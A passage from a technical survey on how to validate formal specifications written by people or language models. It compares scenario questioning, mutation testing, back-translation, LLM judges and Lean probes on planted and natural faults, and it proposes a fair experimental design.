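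Mendoza and colleagues compared ARTEMIS and LTLTalk on 218 requirements for systems such as medical ventilators, aircraft and robots. The faulty specifications were wrong translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which generated up to 1,000 candidates per requirement. A program played the user and answered every question by consulting a formula written by an expert. ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.5 times fewer traces than LTLTalk on average.

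A real user would sometimes answer incorrectly, and any incorrect answer eliminates the intended formula, which is inconsistent with it. If each answer is correct with probability *a*, independently of the others, the intended formula survives *k* questions with probability *a*^*k*. At 98% accuracy, it survives 11 questions 80% of the time and 93 questions 15% of the time. Shorter sessions therefore have a second advantage, which an experiment with perfect answers can't show. But at 90% accuracy, the intended formula survives 11 questions only 31% of the time.

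ARTEMIS may not give the user any sign that this has happened. In *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025), Cunha and Macedo prove that the smallest set of scenarios that separates *N* candidates has between log₂ *N* and *N* − 1 members. When log₂ *N* scenarios are enough, every combination of answers fits exactly one candidate. Two scenarios for four candidates, for instance, allow four combinations of answers, so a user who makes a mistake gets a different candidate. Three scenarios allow eight combinations, four of which fit no candidate, so a user who gave one of those four would know that something is wrong. Asking as few questions as possible removes this protection. Halving has the same weakness, because each answer leaves at least one candidate and the session always ends with a formula.

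The process also selects a formula when every candidate is wrong. For 14% of the requirements, Gemini produced no formula that the experts considered plausible. Mendoza and colleagues added expert-written formulas to the candidates for every requirement, so their simulated user always had a correct option. Without these additions, a real user would have ended up with a wrong formula for that 14%, even after answering every question correctly.

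### When a program answers for the user

Simulated users are common in this kind of research because they are cheap and give the same answers every time. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* also uses one to test its tool, Monty. Monty generates several Java assertions for one English sentence and tests them on the existing code. If a passing assertion and a failing one both look faithful to the sentence, Monty finds an input on which they differ and asks the user about it. For a sentence about inserting an element into a list, Monty asks what should happen when the element is null. In the experiment, the user was a program that evaluated the reference assertion on that input and returned the result.

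The question seldom mattered, because only 15 of the benchmark's 541 tasks with one language model, and 16 with another, led to a question that included a correct candidate. Monty selected the correct candidate in 26 of these 31 cases. A perfect answer should always favour an assertion equivalent to the reference, so the five errors must have come from another step. For example, Monty may have failed to find an input that separated the two assertions.

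An experiment with a simulated user measures whether the questions would lead a perfectly informed and consistent person to the intended specification, and how many questions that would take. In the two-factor account, it measures *s* with *a* fixed at 1. The result is therefore better seen as a limit on what the technique could achieve than as a forecast of how well people would do with it.

The simulated user can't misread a trace, get tired, or have no opinion about a case. It also avoids ambiguity by following one formula throughout, although the experts in the ARTEMIS study listed as many as 64 plausible formulas for a single requirement. An author who hasn't noticed the ambiguity might answer one trace according to one reading and the next according to another, which could eliminate both readings.

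Holding *a* at 1 can also distort comparisons between techniques. ARTEMIS uses up to six times fewer variables per trace than LTLTalk, which is meant to make the traces easier for people to judge. If it does, experiments with a simulated user understate ARTEMIS's advantage. They would overstate the value of a technique that asked fewer but much more confusing questions. Researchers could rerun such experiments with a program that answers incorrectly at various rates to see how quickly the results deteriorate, but they would still need to test people on the same traces to find the right rate.

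### What a surviving mutant means

Mutation can find suspicious places in a specification before anyone has to answer a question. But when a tool such as MutDafny finds a mutant of the program that still passes verification, someone then has to work out why.

Consider the task of finding a number in a list again, with a program that stops at the first match and a specification that only requires the returned position to hold the number. A mutation tool deletes the instruction to stop, so the program returns the last match instead, and the verifier accepts it. There are three possible explanations:

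- The requirement asks for the leftmost position, so the specification is too weak.
- The requirement asks for any position, so the specification leaves the choice open deliberately.
- The precondition rules out repeated numbers, so the first match is also the last, and the mutant is equivalent to the original program.

The verifier gives the same result whether the mutant is equivalent, the specification is too weak, or the specification deliberately allows the changed behaviour. A proof could show that the mutant is equivalent, but the other two cases can be told apart only by checking the requirement.

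Amaral and colleagues ran MutDafny on 794 Dafny programs with 40 mutation operators and produced 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification ruled out 82% of its mutants. Of the 30,459 survivors, 11,035 were in methods that had postconditions. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these, from 24 randomly chosen programs, and concluded that 77 pointed to a weakness and 157 were equivalent to the original. They could not reach a conclusion about the other 50.

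The 77 survivors that pointed to a weakness involved only five specifications. One of these, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a program could satisfy it by leaving the tree unchanged. Other researchers had already found three of the five weaknesses, two of them by testing specifications against faulty programs written by a language model. This is some evidence that the weaknesses are real. The examination took one person eight hours, and at that pace all 11,035 survivors would take more than 300 hours.

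We can't calculate a detection rate from these five weak specifications, or from the ten bugs that IronSpec found, because the total number of faults is unknown. Amaral and colleagues also had no separate category for specifications that were deliberately permissive, so calling a specification weak required judging what its author wanted.

A mutant can also fail verification when the specification is weak. To verify a loop, Dafny needs invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through it. If the invariants in the search program described the position as the first match so far, the mutant that returns the last match would violate them and Dafny would reject it, even though the postcondition would be just as weak as before. Amaral and colleagues note that changing a loop can also make verification fail because Dafny can no longer prove that the loop ends. The figure of 82% may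 therefore overstate how well the contracts constrain the programs' results.

IronSpec, by Goldweber and colleagues, mutates the specification instead of the program. It also includes sanity checks and a method for writing specification tests by hand. In the search example, a mutation might add the condition that no earlier position holds the number, which the unchanged program meets. A mutant strictly stronger than the original can't be equivalent to it, which rules out one of the three explanations, but the developer must still decide whether the original specification allowed that freedom deliberately. According to Amaral and colleagues, this mutation technique found two faults in 14 Dafny methods.

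A third option is to mutate the tests. Amaral and colleagues describe earlier work by Lahiri that does this without needing a program. In the search example, the correct output for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] is position 1. If the output is changed to 3, the specification should reject it, but the weak specification accepts it. This again depends on the requirement, because 3 is also correct if any position of 20 is acceptable.

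### A mutation audit of two agents that agree

A high mutation score can also give false reassurance about a specification that a model wrote. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had two language models independently formalize each of 96 sets of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, such as age limits. One model wrote a Dafny specification. The other, given the names and types of the specification's variables but not its thresholds, wrote a program that decides who is eligible. Dafny then checked whether the program returned "eligible" exactly when the specification did.

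When the two agreed, Maji audited the specification with mutants that were always true, contradicted themselves, shifted a boundary or reversed a comparison. The specification passed if Dafny rejected every mutant. The next table omits documents for which a model failed to produce output that could be compared.

| Model that wrote the specification | Model that wrote the program | Agreed | Passed the audit |
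|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 54 of 91 | 54 of 54 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 44 of 83 | 43 of 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 13 of 91 | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 33 of 96 | 33 of 33 |

Both failures exposed real problems. In one, the models had agreed on a specification that no patient could meet. In the other, the program called the specification and returned its answer, so agreement between the two was not evidence that either was correct. Maji caught the second problem with a separate check for such calls, run before the mutants.

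The 142 passes are much less informative. The program has to match the specification exactly, so Dafny should reject any mutant that changes the meaning, whether or not the original meaning was right. In an earlier version of the experiment, Maji gave both models the same list of facts, already extracted from the document, so they had little opportunity to disagree. Verification succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents and the audit caught every mutant, but an error in the shared list would have gone undetected.

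The experiment had no reference specifications, so it can't show how many of the agreed specifications were faithful. Suppose a document requires patients to be older than 18, and both models write "at least 18". Shifting the boundary produces the mutant "older than 18", which is the correct specification. Dafny rejects the mutant because it doesn't match the program, and the audit counts that rejection in favour of the faulty specification.

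## Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A validator's detection rate on planted faults predicts its performance in use only if real faults are about as easy to find or the difference is known. If a validator detects a share *D* of planted faults, and *e* is again the ease of finding real faults relative to planted ones, it will detect a share *e* × *D* of real ones.

A team that only wants to choose between two validators doesn't need to know *e* if it is about the same for both. If *e* differs, the team could choose the worse validator. Suppose one validator catches 90% of planted faults and has an *e* of 0.6, while another catches 80% and has an *e* of 0.9. The first then catches 54% of real faults and the second 72%.

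### Evidence from software testing

In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward defended mutation testing with two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that people write programs that are close to correct. The coupling hypothesis is that tests that catch every simple fault will also catch nearly all complicated ones. Jeff Offutt tested the coupling hypothesis on small programs in 1992. Tests that caught all the single mutations also caught over 99% of double mutations, which supports the hypothesis, but double mutations are still artificial.

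In 2005, James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche found that mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults in the one program for which they had real faults. Faults planted by hand were harder to detect.

René Just and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2014, using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For 73% of these faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. For another 10%, creating such mutants would have required new or stronger mutation operators. The remaining 17% had no corresponding mutants, often because the repair changed an algorithm or removed code. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code each suite ran.

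Mike Papadakis and colleagues qualified this result in 2018. Large test suites catch more mutants and more real faults because they are large, and among suites of the same size, the number of mutants caught was only weakly correlated with the number of real faults caught. The suites with the highest mutation scores still caught significantly more real faults than random suites of equal size. Mutants can therefore help somewhat in choosing between test suites, but a mutation score is a poor estimate of the share of real faults a suite will catch.

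### What carries over to specifications

The coupling hypothesis is plausible for tests because a larger fault usually changes a program's output on more inputs. The same reasoning applies to validators that use scenarios or tests. A set of scenarios that distinguishes a formula from each of its small mutants will probably also distinguish it from most versions with larger faults.

Larger errors aren't necessarily easier for a person or model to notice when reading a specification. A missing condition can greatly change the specification's meaning and leave nothing on the page to attract attention.

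The competent programmer hypothesis holds for some specification errors. Students often leave out a single "always", as a mutation operator would. Other errors are further from the correct text. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex formalized "no common factor" as "not both even".

Researchers also have much less material for directly comparing planted faults in specifications with real ones. Just and colleagues took real faults from repair histories, where each repair came with a test that failed before the repair and passed after it. Specifications seldom have such tests, and when Amaral and colleagues searched the histories of Dafny projects, they excluded repairs to specifications.

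### What audits of natural errors have found

Amster and colleagues cite a hand audit of a verified-programming benchmark from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of which a language model had translated from another language. Of the specifications they read, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% too weak and another 15% poorly translated. Some of the weak ones had lost content in translation, while others were already incomplete in the human-written original.

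They read only specifications for which a model had already produced a verified program, five for each combination of language and source. The sample therefore excluded specifications that no program can satisfy. It may also over-represent weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy.

Ansari and Liza (2026) found a different pattern in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*. They used P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with human-written solutions, and had the model o3-mini translate each step of a solution into logic. A solver then checked whether the step followed from the premises its author had cited. Ansari and Liza randomly selected 50 of the 1,075 steps that passed and compared each translation with the English. They judged 46 faithful, three too strong, one changed in some other way, and none too weak.

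A weak statement is easier to derive than a strong one, so weak translations should have been overrepresented among the steps that passed the solver's check, from which the sample was drawn. The sample of 50 contained none, but the true share could still be nearly 6%. Translations that were too strong would more often have failed the check. Of the 39 steps that did not follow even from all the premises together, Ansari and Liza attributed 11 to translation errors, 21 to human reasoning and 7 to the dataset's own annotations.

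Those annotations, which formalize the premises and conclusions, had many more problems. Of 763 that the software could parse, 354 did not support the answer that the dataset gives. A wrong answer would cause the same symptom, so not all of these are misformalizations. Automatic checks matched 208 of them to a known pattern:

| Pattern | Annotations |
|---|---|
| The conclusion uses a predicate that no premise mentions | 75 |
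| The same thing has inconsistent names | 45 |
| The conclusion names an individual that no premise mentions | 37 |
| A variable has no quantifier | 28 |
| Replacing one symbol in the conclusion restores the expected answer | 23 |

Mutation operators rarely give one thing two names, although they do replace one name with another. The notation also matters, because Lean and Dafny reject undeclared names, which would expose many such naming slips before anyone validated the specification.

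In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements in ProofNet, a mathematics benchmark, or nearly a third. In each of three rounds, they read every statement, ran an automatic prover and looked for proofs that exploited a flaw, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. They used the prover to find flaws that reading had missed, so an audit by reading alone might well have found fewer.

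The best-known count from industry is the hardware researchers' estimate of about 20% vacuous passes, which covers only faults that a machine can detect without referring to the requirement.

These audits' findings conflict on whether natural errors tend to make a specification too weak or too strong, and the audits differ in authors, notation and sampling method. Ansari and Liza's 50 translations contained four errors, none of them a plain negation. The errors included an "or" read as exclusive, an added condition and a quantifier with too wide a range. By contrast, Amster and colleagues used negation for 92% of their faulty Isabelle statements.

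### The same detectors on planted and natural errors

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested the same validators on their planted faults and on ConsistencyCheck, a dataset whose errors nobody planted. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, built ConsistencyCheck from statements in two published benchmarks, miniF2F and ProofNet. Six annotators, all active researchers in Lean and related fields, judged whether each statement matched its English source, and a third expert settled disagreements. About a third of the statements are faulty.

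The false-alarm rates and *d*′ values below are calculated from the published scores.

| Validator | Planted: detection | Planted: false alarms | Planted: *d*′ | Natural: detection | Natural: false alarms | Natural: *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | 84% | 18% | 1.9 | 65% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 66% | 0.7 | 64% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 23% | 1.8 | 49% | 2% | 2.1 |
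| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81% | 28% | 1.5 | 73% | 13% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 55% | 1.3 | 68% | 8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 58% | 1.1 | 87% | 38% | 1.5 |

FormalRx-8B is Qwen3-8B after training on planted faults. That training raised macro recall on planted faults from 61% to 83%, but on natural errors only from 66% to 69%. Most of what the model learned was therefore specific to the planted set. It also had an advantage on that set because its training had included the correct originals of most test items.

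The drop in FormalRx-8B's F1, from 0.88 to 0.60 on ConsistencyCheck, overstates how much its performance worsened, because faults are rarer in ConsistencyCheck and that alone lowers F1. If its detection and false-alarm rates had not changed, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.76.

The five general-purpose models also detected a smaller share of the natural errors, but their *d*′ did not fall. They raised far fewer false alarms, so under the bell-curve model they were only less ready to reject statements. The difference in false alarms may come from the faithful items. More than half of the correct statements behind the planted set come from Lean's mathematical library, where a theorem's conditions may be stated elsewhere in the file. In one pair that counts as faithful, the English description has several conditions but the formal statement is only that *F* has a limit, so a judge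 could reasonably reject it. The models may also have seen the published statements of miniF2F and ProofNet in training and learned to accept them.

The natural detection rate divided by the planted one, *e*, is 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.78 for FormalRx-8B and 0.97 for GPT-5.2. Since *e* varies with the validator, even for the same faults, a team can't measure it with one validator and apply it to another. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had found 10 real faults, a team would estimate a total of about 12 using its detection rate on planted faults, but about 20 using its rate on natural errors.

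The ranking was more consistent. The order of the five general-purpose models by *d*′ is the same on both sets, except that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5-mini swap places. This resembles the result from software testing, where mutants were more useful for comparing test suites than for predicting how many real faults each would catch. The evidence is limited because it comes from five models and one formal language, and Wang and colleagues note that ConsistencyCheck's labelling criteria vary between types of error.

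A second natural set, EPLA, has reference data with known quality problems. FormalRx-8B detected 49% of the errors there, slightly fewer than the 53% that Qwen3-8B detected without the training.

Mohammad and Sheikh also tested their detector on both planted and real errors. It derives consequences from the English statement and uses a prover to check whether the formal candidate has the same ones. Most of their benchmark, DriftBench, contains faults planted by fixed rules, but 384 pairs come from a language model's translations, which two experts labelled. On these pairs, the detector agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, close to the 0.81 between the two experts, while a direct judge reached 0.58. The detector also beat the judge on planted faults, but its design helped somewhat there, because it generates consequences aimed at the same classes of fault that the benchmark's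 rules produce.

### Faults made by rules and by models

In FaithformBench, released in August 2026, Cornish and colleagues found little difference overall between rule-made and model-made errors. The average shift in the share of each outcome ranged from 1.4 percentage points for Herald to 4.2 for Goedel. Goedel and another translator, Stepfun, produced provable theorems from false steps 2 to 5 points more often when the errors came from fixed rules.

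This is reassuring about the choice of method, but it compares only two kinds of planted fault, which could agree closely and still both differ from natural errors.

FaithformBench may be more useful as a source of natural misformalizations. In one case, the researchers changed a number in the English to make a step false. Kimina, the translator, then introduced an error nobody had planted by declaring *x* a natural number instead of a real number. The step assumes that 3 to the power *x* is 5, which is impossible for a natural number, so the formal theorem can be proved from a contradiction. That proof shows that the translation is unfaithful, provided that the English step really is false.

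Experimenters could give such pairs to a validator in place of mutated formulas. Cornish and colleagues have published the output of four specialized translators on 25,568 true and false steps, so there is plenty of material. That material would over-represent mistakes that turn a false statement into a true one, because the proof can't expose an error that leaves a false statement false.

### Reweighting by type of fault

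If planted faults differ from real ones mainly in how often each type occurs, the experimenter can correct for the difference. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of real faults that belong to type *i*, and *D*ᵢ the detection rate on planted faults of that type. The expected detection rate on real faults is then

*D* = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … .

GPT-4's back-translation in Clover caught 40% of the weakened contracts and 70% of the contracts that described the wrong behaviour. Bursuc and colleagues found 9 weak specifications for every 15 poor translations. If a poor translation is roughly equivalent to a contract that describes the wrong behaviour, weighting the two detection rates by this mix (0.375 and 0.625) gives an overall rate of 59%. A different mix could give anywhere from 40% to 70%.

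DriftBench allows the same calculation for several methods. It has four classes of fault, including changed quantifiers and dropped conditions. The hardest to detect is type coercion, where the formal statement uses the wrong kind of mathematical object. The next table uses the published detection rates, with each method's threshold set to give about 3% false alarms. It keeps the other three classes in the benchmark's proportions and leaves out items that combine several faults.

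| Method | Type coercions | Other three classes | Overall if 15% are type coercions | Overall if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether the statement is provable | 18% | 48% | 44% | 33% |
| Back-translation | 40% | 62% | 59% | 51% |
| Direct judge | 42% | 68% | 64% | 55% |
| Comparing consequences | 66% | 93% | 89% | 79% |

Type coercions make up about 15% of the faults in the benchmark. Raising their share to 50% lowers the rates by 8 to 11 points but doesn't change the order of the methods. No mix of fault classes could put back-translation ahead of the direct judge here, because the direct judge has a higher rate in all four classes.

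The weights are hard to find. In a pilot study of 400 machine translations, Mohammad and Sheikh found that their four classes covered 94% of the natural errors, but they don't report the share of each class. ConsistencyCheck and EPLA label statements only as faithful or faulty. FormalRx has counts for 28 types, led by missing premises at 14%, but a model planted one fault for every type that it thought could apply to a statement. The counts therefore show mainly how often each type is possible, although Wang and colleagues suggest that they reflect how often each type occurs naturally. The right weights will also change as better models write the specifications.

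Reweighting can also magnify sampling error. In Amster and colleagues' Lean set, only 29 of the 665 faulty statements replace "for all" with "there exists". If a validator caught 26 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate on that type would be about 74% to 96%. That uncertainty hardly affects the benchmark's overall rate, but it would greatly affect the reweighted rate if half of all real faults were of this type.

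Weighting the results to match the natural mix of fault types doesn't correct for differences in difficulty within a type, even if the weights are exact. A planted missing condition may be easier to notice than a natural one, which the specification's author may have left out because it seemed too obvious to state. A change in the mix alone can't lower the overall detection rate below the lowest rate for any one type. So if a validator catches at least 70% of every type of planted fault but only 50% of natural errors, either the natural errors are harder to catch within their types or some of them belong to types that the experiment left out.

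### Faults without a detection rate

Some types of fault have no *D*ᵢ to put into the formula. CloverBench contains no contract that is too strong, although three of the four errors in Ansari and Liza's sample made a statement too strong. Experiments that edit formulas give no rates for requirements that nobody wrote down or for false assumptions about the environment. Benchmarks whose specifications contain no definitions of their own, such as CloverBench, cannot include wrongly defined predicates.

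Mohammad and Sheikh add "convention drift", in which the formal statement follows a different convention from the English but has the same consequences, so their detector misses it. Their example is a theorem about groups, formalized for monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. According to the theorem, a structure-preserving map is injective (never sends two elements to the same place) if it sends only the identity to the identity. This is false for monoids, since adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0 but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. So the example is an ordinary fault that a prover could expose, and it remains unknown how common real convention drift is.

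Because some types of real fault have no rate, reweighting can give only a range for the overall rate. If those types make up a share *u* of real faults, and the reweighted rate for the others is *D*, the overall rate lies between (1 − *u*)*D* and (1 − *u*)*D* + *u*. For example, if *D* is 90% and *u* is 30%, the overall rate is between 63% and 93%.

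## Why techniques are seldom compared, and what a fair comparison needs

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how many of the same planted faults people find with back-translation, scenarios and mutation. The closest studies compare automatic methods on shared items, using a model or a prover instead of a human reviewer. The claimcheck and Mathesis experiments compared back-translation with a direct judge and reached opposite results. Two other benchmarks cover a wider range of methods.

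### DriftBench

Mohammad and Sheikh presented DriftBench at a machine-learning workshop in 2026. It uses four classes of planted fault: changed quantifiers, dropped conditions, type coercions, and a class labelled C, which apparently covers changes to the conclusion. The next table gives the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of about 3% (2% for type-checking).

| Method | All faults | Quantifiers | Dropped conditions | Class C | Type coercions |
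|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-checking | 11% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 31% |
| Provability | 41% | 46% | 62% | 33% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 59% | 66% | 61% | 59% | 40% |
| Direct judge | 63% | 74% | 67% | 64% | 42% |
| Generic probes | 83% | 89% | 88% | 84% | 55% |
| Targeted probes | 90% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 66% |

Type-checking rejects a candidate that is not well formed in Lean, and provability rejects one that Lean fails to prove within a time limit. The last two rows are versions of Mohammad and Sheikh's own method. A language model writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the English theorem, and Lean checks whether each one follows from the candidate.

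By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. A candidate that omits "nonempty" implies that the empty set contains a maximum point. That doesn't follow from the theorem, so this probe exposes the fault.

Probes have more trouble with a candidate that is true but is not the intended statement. Suppose the candidate swaps the quantifiers, so that for every point *y* some point *x* is at least as high. This is always true, because *x* can be *y*. As with equivalence proofs between theorems, any true probe can be proved in Lean without using the candidate, so the probe exposes the fault only if the prover is too weak to find such a proof. Mohammad and Sheikh expect a stronger prover to reduce false alarms, but it could also make faults of this kind harder to catch.

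The targeted probes are designed around the benchmark's own fault classes. For each class, a fixed rule damages the English theorem, and a model then writes probes that distinguish the damaged version from the original. Targeting accounts for only about 6 of the 26 points by which the best version beats the direct judge, since generic probes already reach 83%. But when Mohammad and Sheikh removed the probes that test for dropped conditions, the F1 score fell by 9 points, with almost all of the loss in that class. The method could have just as much trouble with faults that no probe is designed to catch.

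The published figures also contain errors. The composition table adds up to 2,132 items, but the stated total is 2,183. The abstract attributes provability's 41.2% to type-checking. Type-checking has a reported F1 of 0.27, but a method that catches 11.4% of faults can't score above 0.20 even if it raises no false alarms. The large differences between methods may well be real, but the four-point gap between back-translation and the direct judge is too small to rely on.

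### Numerical, semantic and vacuity checks

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, compared three checks on Lean statements:

- The numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points.
- The semantic check combines a direct judge with back-translation, and flags a statement if either objects.
- The vacuity check looks for trivial proofs. If a full proof exists, it also replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and sees whether the proof still works. If it does, the theorem's conditions probably contradict each other.

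They ran the checks on 351 textbook translations released by Zhang and colleagues, 367 statements from ProofNet, and 621 statements from research projects (a set called RLM25). Experts then reviewed the flags on statements that count as correct in the datasets.

| Check | Textbook: flags | Textbook: false alarms | ProofNet: flags | ProofNet: false alarms | RLM25: flags | RLM25: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
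| Numerical | 76 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Semantic | 151 | 25 | 203 | 17 | 367 | 143 |
| Vacuity | 23 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 195 | 35 | 208 | 19 | 373 | 149 |

The totals imply that the semantic check also flagged at least 82 of the 85 statements that the numerical check flagged on ProofNet, but only about 43 of the 76 on the textbook set.

Most of the remaining 33 or so were accurate translations of false English statements. One textbook statement bounds the error of a Taylor approximation using a single constant *C* for every degree. For *e*^*z* and degree 1, the bound becomes |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², which fails when *z* is close enough to zero. The Lean translation is accurate, so every model-based method accepted it, and only the numerical check flagged it.

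Mei and Douglas count that flag as a success because they want a library of true theorems, but in a test of faithfulness it would be a false alarm. Among textbook statements labelled correct, the numerical and vacuity checks together found 31 source defects that the semantic check had missed, but only 3 such translation defects.

Mei and Douglas also built their own set from a handbook of mathematical functions. It includes 160 planted faults, 40 library statements, and 40 copies of those statements with renamed variables, which serve as control rewrites. Four of the 80 library statements and copies are incorrect.

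| Method | Planted faults flagged, of 160 | Originals and renamed copies flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check | 1 | 6 |
| Numerical check | 111 | 0 |
| Back-translation | 152 | 21 |
| Direct judge (GPT-5.5) | 155 | 15 |
| All three checks combined | 157 | 27 |
| LeanScorer | 159 | 43 |

Unlike in the claimcheck experiment, the direct judge did better than back-translation on both counts, but only by a few items. The vacuity check is meant to catch faults that make a theorem's conditions impossible to satisfy, but it caught none of the 20 faults of this kind, probably because the damaged statements had no finished proofs for it to test.

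On the full set, the combined checks missed 5 of 289 incorrect statements and the direct judge missed 28. Much of that difference comes from how Mei and Douglas chose the statements. On the planted faults, historical errors and misprints, the combined checks missed 5 and the direct judge missed 8. The direct judge's other 20 misses were among 105 statements, 100 of which came from the project's log of corrected errors. The numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those 100, so many errors are in the benchmark because these checks can catch them.

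The combined checks also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for the direct judge. Both methods have a *d*′ of about 2.2, so under the bell-curve model they differ mainly in that the combined checks reject statements more readily.

Human review and proof can find different errors too. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, had a model write each Lean specification in two forms, one easy to read and one that a computer can run on tests. Proving that the two forms agree exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and several model judges. Experts then read 300 of the problems and found errors in 21. In nine of these errors, both forms contained the same misunderstanding, so proving that they agree could not have exposed it. The experts missed one error, which the researchers found only when they tried to prove the programs correct.

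### Why comparisons are scarce

Techniques need different inputs. A direct judge needs only a requirement and a specification. Program mutation also needs a program, and part of the vacuity check needs a proof. Somebody has to write the scenarios, and Cunha and Macedo describe this as burdensome enough that users may skip it. Most benchmarks contain only pairs of English and formal text, so researchers can't run program mutation on them.

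Techniques also return different things. A direct judge returns a verdict, a mutation tool returns a list of surviving mutants, and a scenario tool returns a question. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that the usual filters decide whether to keep a statement without identifying which part is unfaithful. Knowing which part is wrong can matter to the person making the repair. In the seminar report by Chechik and colleagues, Alcino Cunha describes a large study of hints for students learning to write specifications, in which only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved the students' immediate performance.

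Dai and colleagues ran into both problems when they tested their method, which accepts a specification if a model produces equivalent versions of it in two artificial languages. They compared it with majority voting and with a round trip through English, using the same tasks and 30 model responses per task. They left out tools that question a user because they were comparing methods that work without one. They also left out a score based on back-translation because it ranks candidates, so they would have had to invent a rule for accepting one.

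Even the three methods they kept did not accept specifications for the same tasks. On one set of programming tasks, their own method accepted a specification for 30% of tasks, the round trip for 65% and voting for 73%. Only 39% of the tasks had a correct specification among the initial candidates, so the other two methods must have accepted wrong ones for many tasks. But a method that accepts specifications for few tasks may be handling only the easy ones, so a fair comparison also has to count the tasks for which each method accepts none.

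Another obstacle is that researchers often test a whole system at once. Amster and colleagues observe that several earlier tools use back-translation internally, but that the published results cover only each system's overall gain. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that its pipeline detected 63 of 64 faults planted in the requirements for a dialysis machine, but the experiment tested no other technique on those faults.

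A test of a whole system can also leave the cause of a result unclear. When Maji reversed the roles of two models, their agreement rate fell from 53% to 14%. The cause could be a difference in ability or in how literally each model reads a document, and Maji acknowledges that the design can't separate the two.

Qualified reviewers are hard to find. A pilot study in *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026) had six participants, all experts in formal verification. In a seminar report, Chechik and colleagues write that validation is under-taught and often specific to one domain, so an expert in the notation may not know how the system should behave. They also write that the field has no shared definitions of what makes a specification good. Larger studies are possible when the task is simpler. In an experiment by Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin, described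 in the same report, 181 people read logical formulas.

Finally, models change faster than researchers can publish. Amster and colleagues found that back-translation helped weak judges a lot but hardly helped the strongest one, so a ranking of techniques may not hold when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was no longer a reliable critic of newer models' translations, since only 4 of its 54 rejections were clearly due to translation errors. Mohammad and Sheikh describe DriftBench's direct judge only as a frontier model, so readers can't tell how out of date its 63% is.

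### A design that would be fair

Every item should contain a requirement, a specification and a working program, so that each technique has what it needs. Small Dafny programs would do, since CloverBench already supplies all three. Each requirement should come with several specifications, including the original, a control rewrite and one with a planted fault. A reviewer should see only one specification per requirement, because comparing two would reveal the edit.

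Some items should contain real mistakes, so that the experimenter can estimate how much easier planted faults are to find than real ones with each technique. These items need a complete answer key, which is hard to obtain. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) compared automatic probes with a review by professional analysts. The requirements the analysts flagged were more likely to fail a probe, but 45% of the others failed one too. Nobody could tell how many of those failures were false alarms, because the analysts had not looked for every fault. In a fair comparison, experts should judge every objection to a real specification without knowing which technique raised it.

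Reviewers would then work with different aids:

- One group reads only the requirement and the formula.
- Another also gets an English description written without sight of the requirement.
- The scenario group judges concrete behaviours, and a program reports any answer that conflicts with the specification.
- The mutation group sees changed programs that still pass verification, each with an input on which it behaves differently from the original.

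At the end, everyone should answer the same questions: whether the specification is faithful, where any fault is, and how confident they are. The location separates people who found the fault from those who rejected the specification by luck. The confidence ratings let the experimenter compare techniques at the same false-alarm rate, as Mohammad and Sheikh did for automatic methods. They would also show whether an aid makes people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for finding errors in AI agents' work, which reduced the time people needed to find them but increased false confidence.

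The reviewers should know the domain. For example, nurses who use infusion pumps can notice that a specification omits an alarm, but a logician probably can't. The reviewers should also train in the technique they use, with practice items that don't appear in the test.

If each person uses several techniques, each technique should come first, second and last equally often across people, and each person should get different items each time. In the pilot study, six experts did two tasks on almost the same program. By the second task they already knew the program and only had to find another flaw, so their times for the two interfaces aren't directly comparable.

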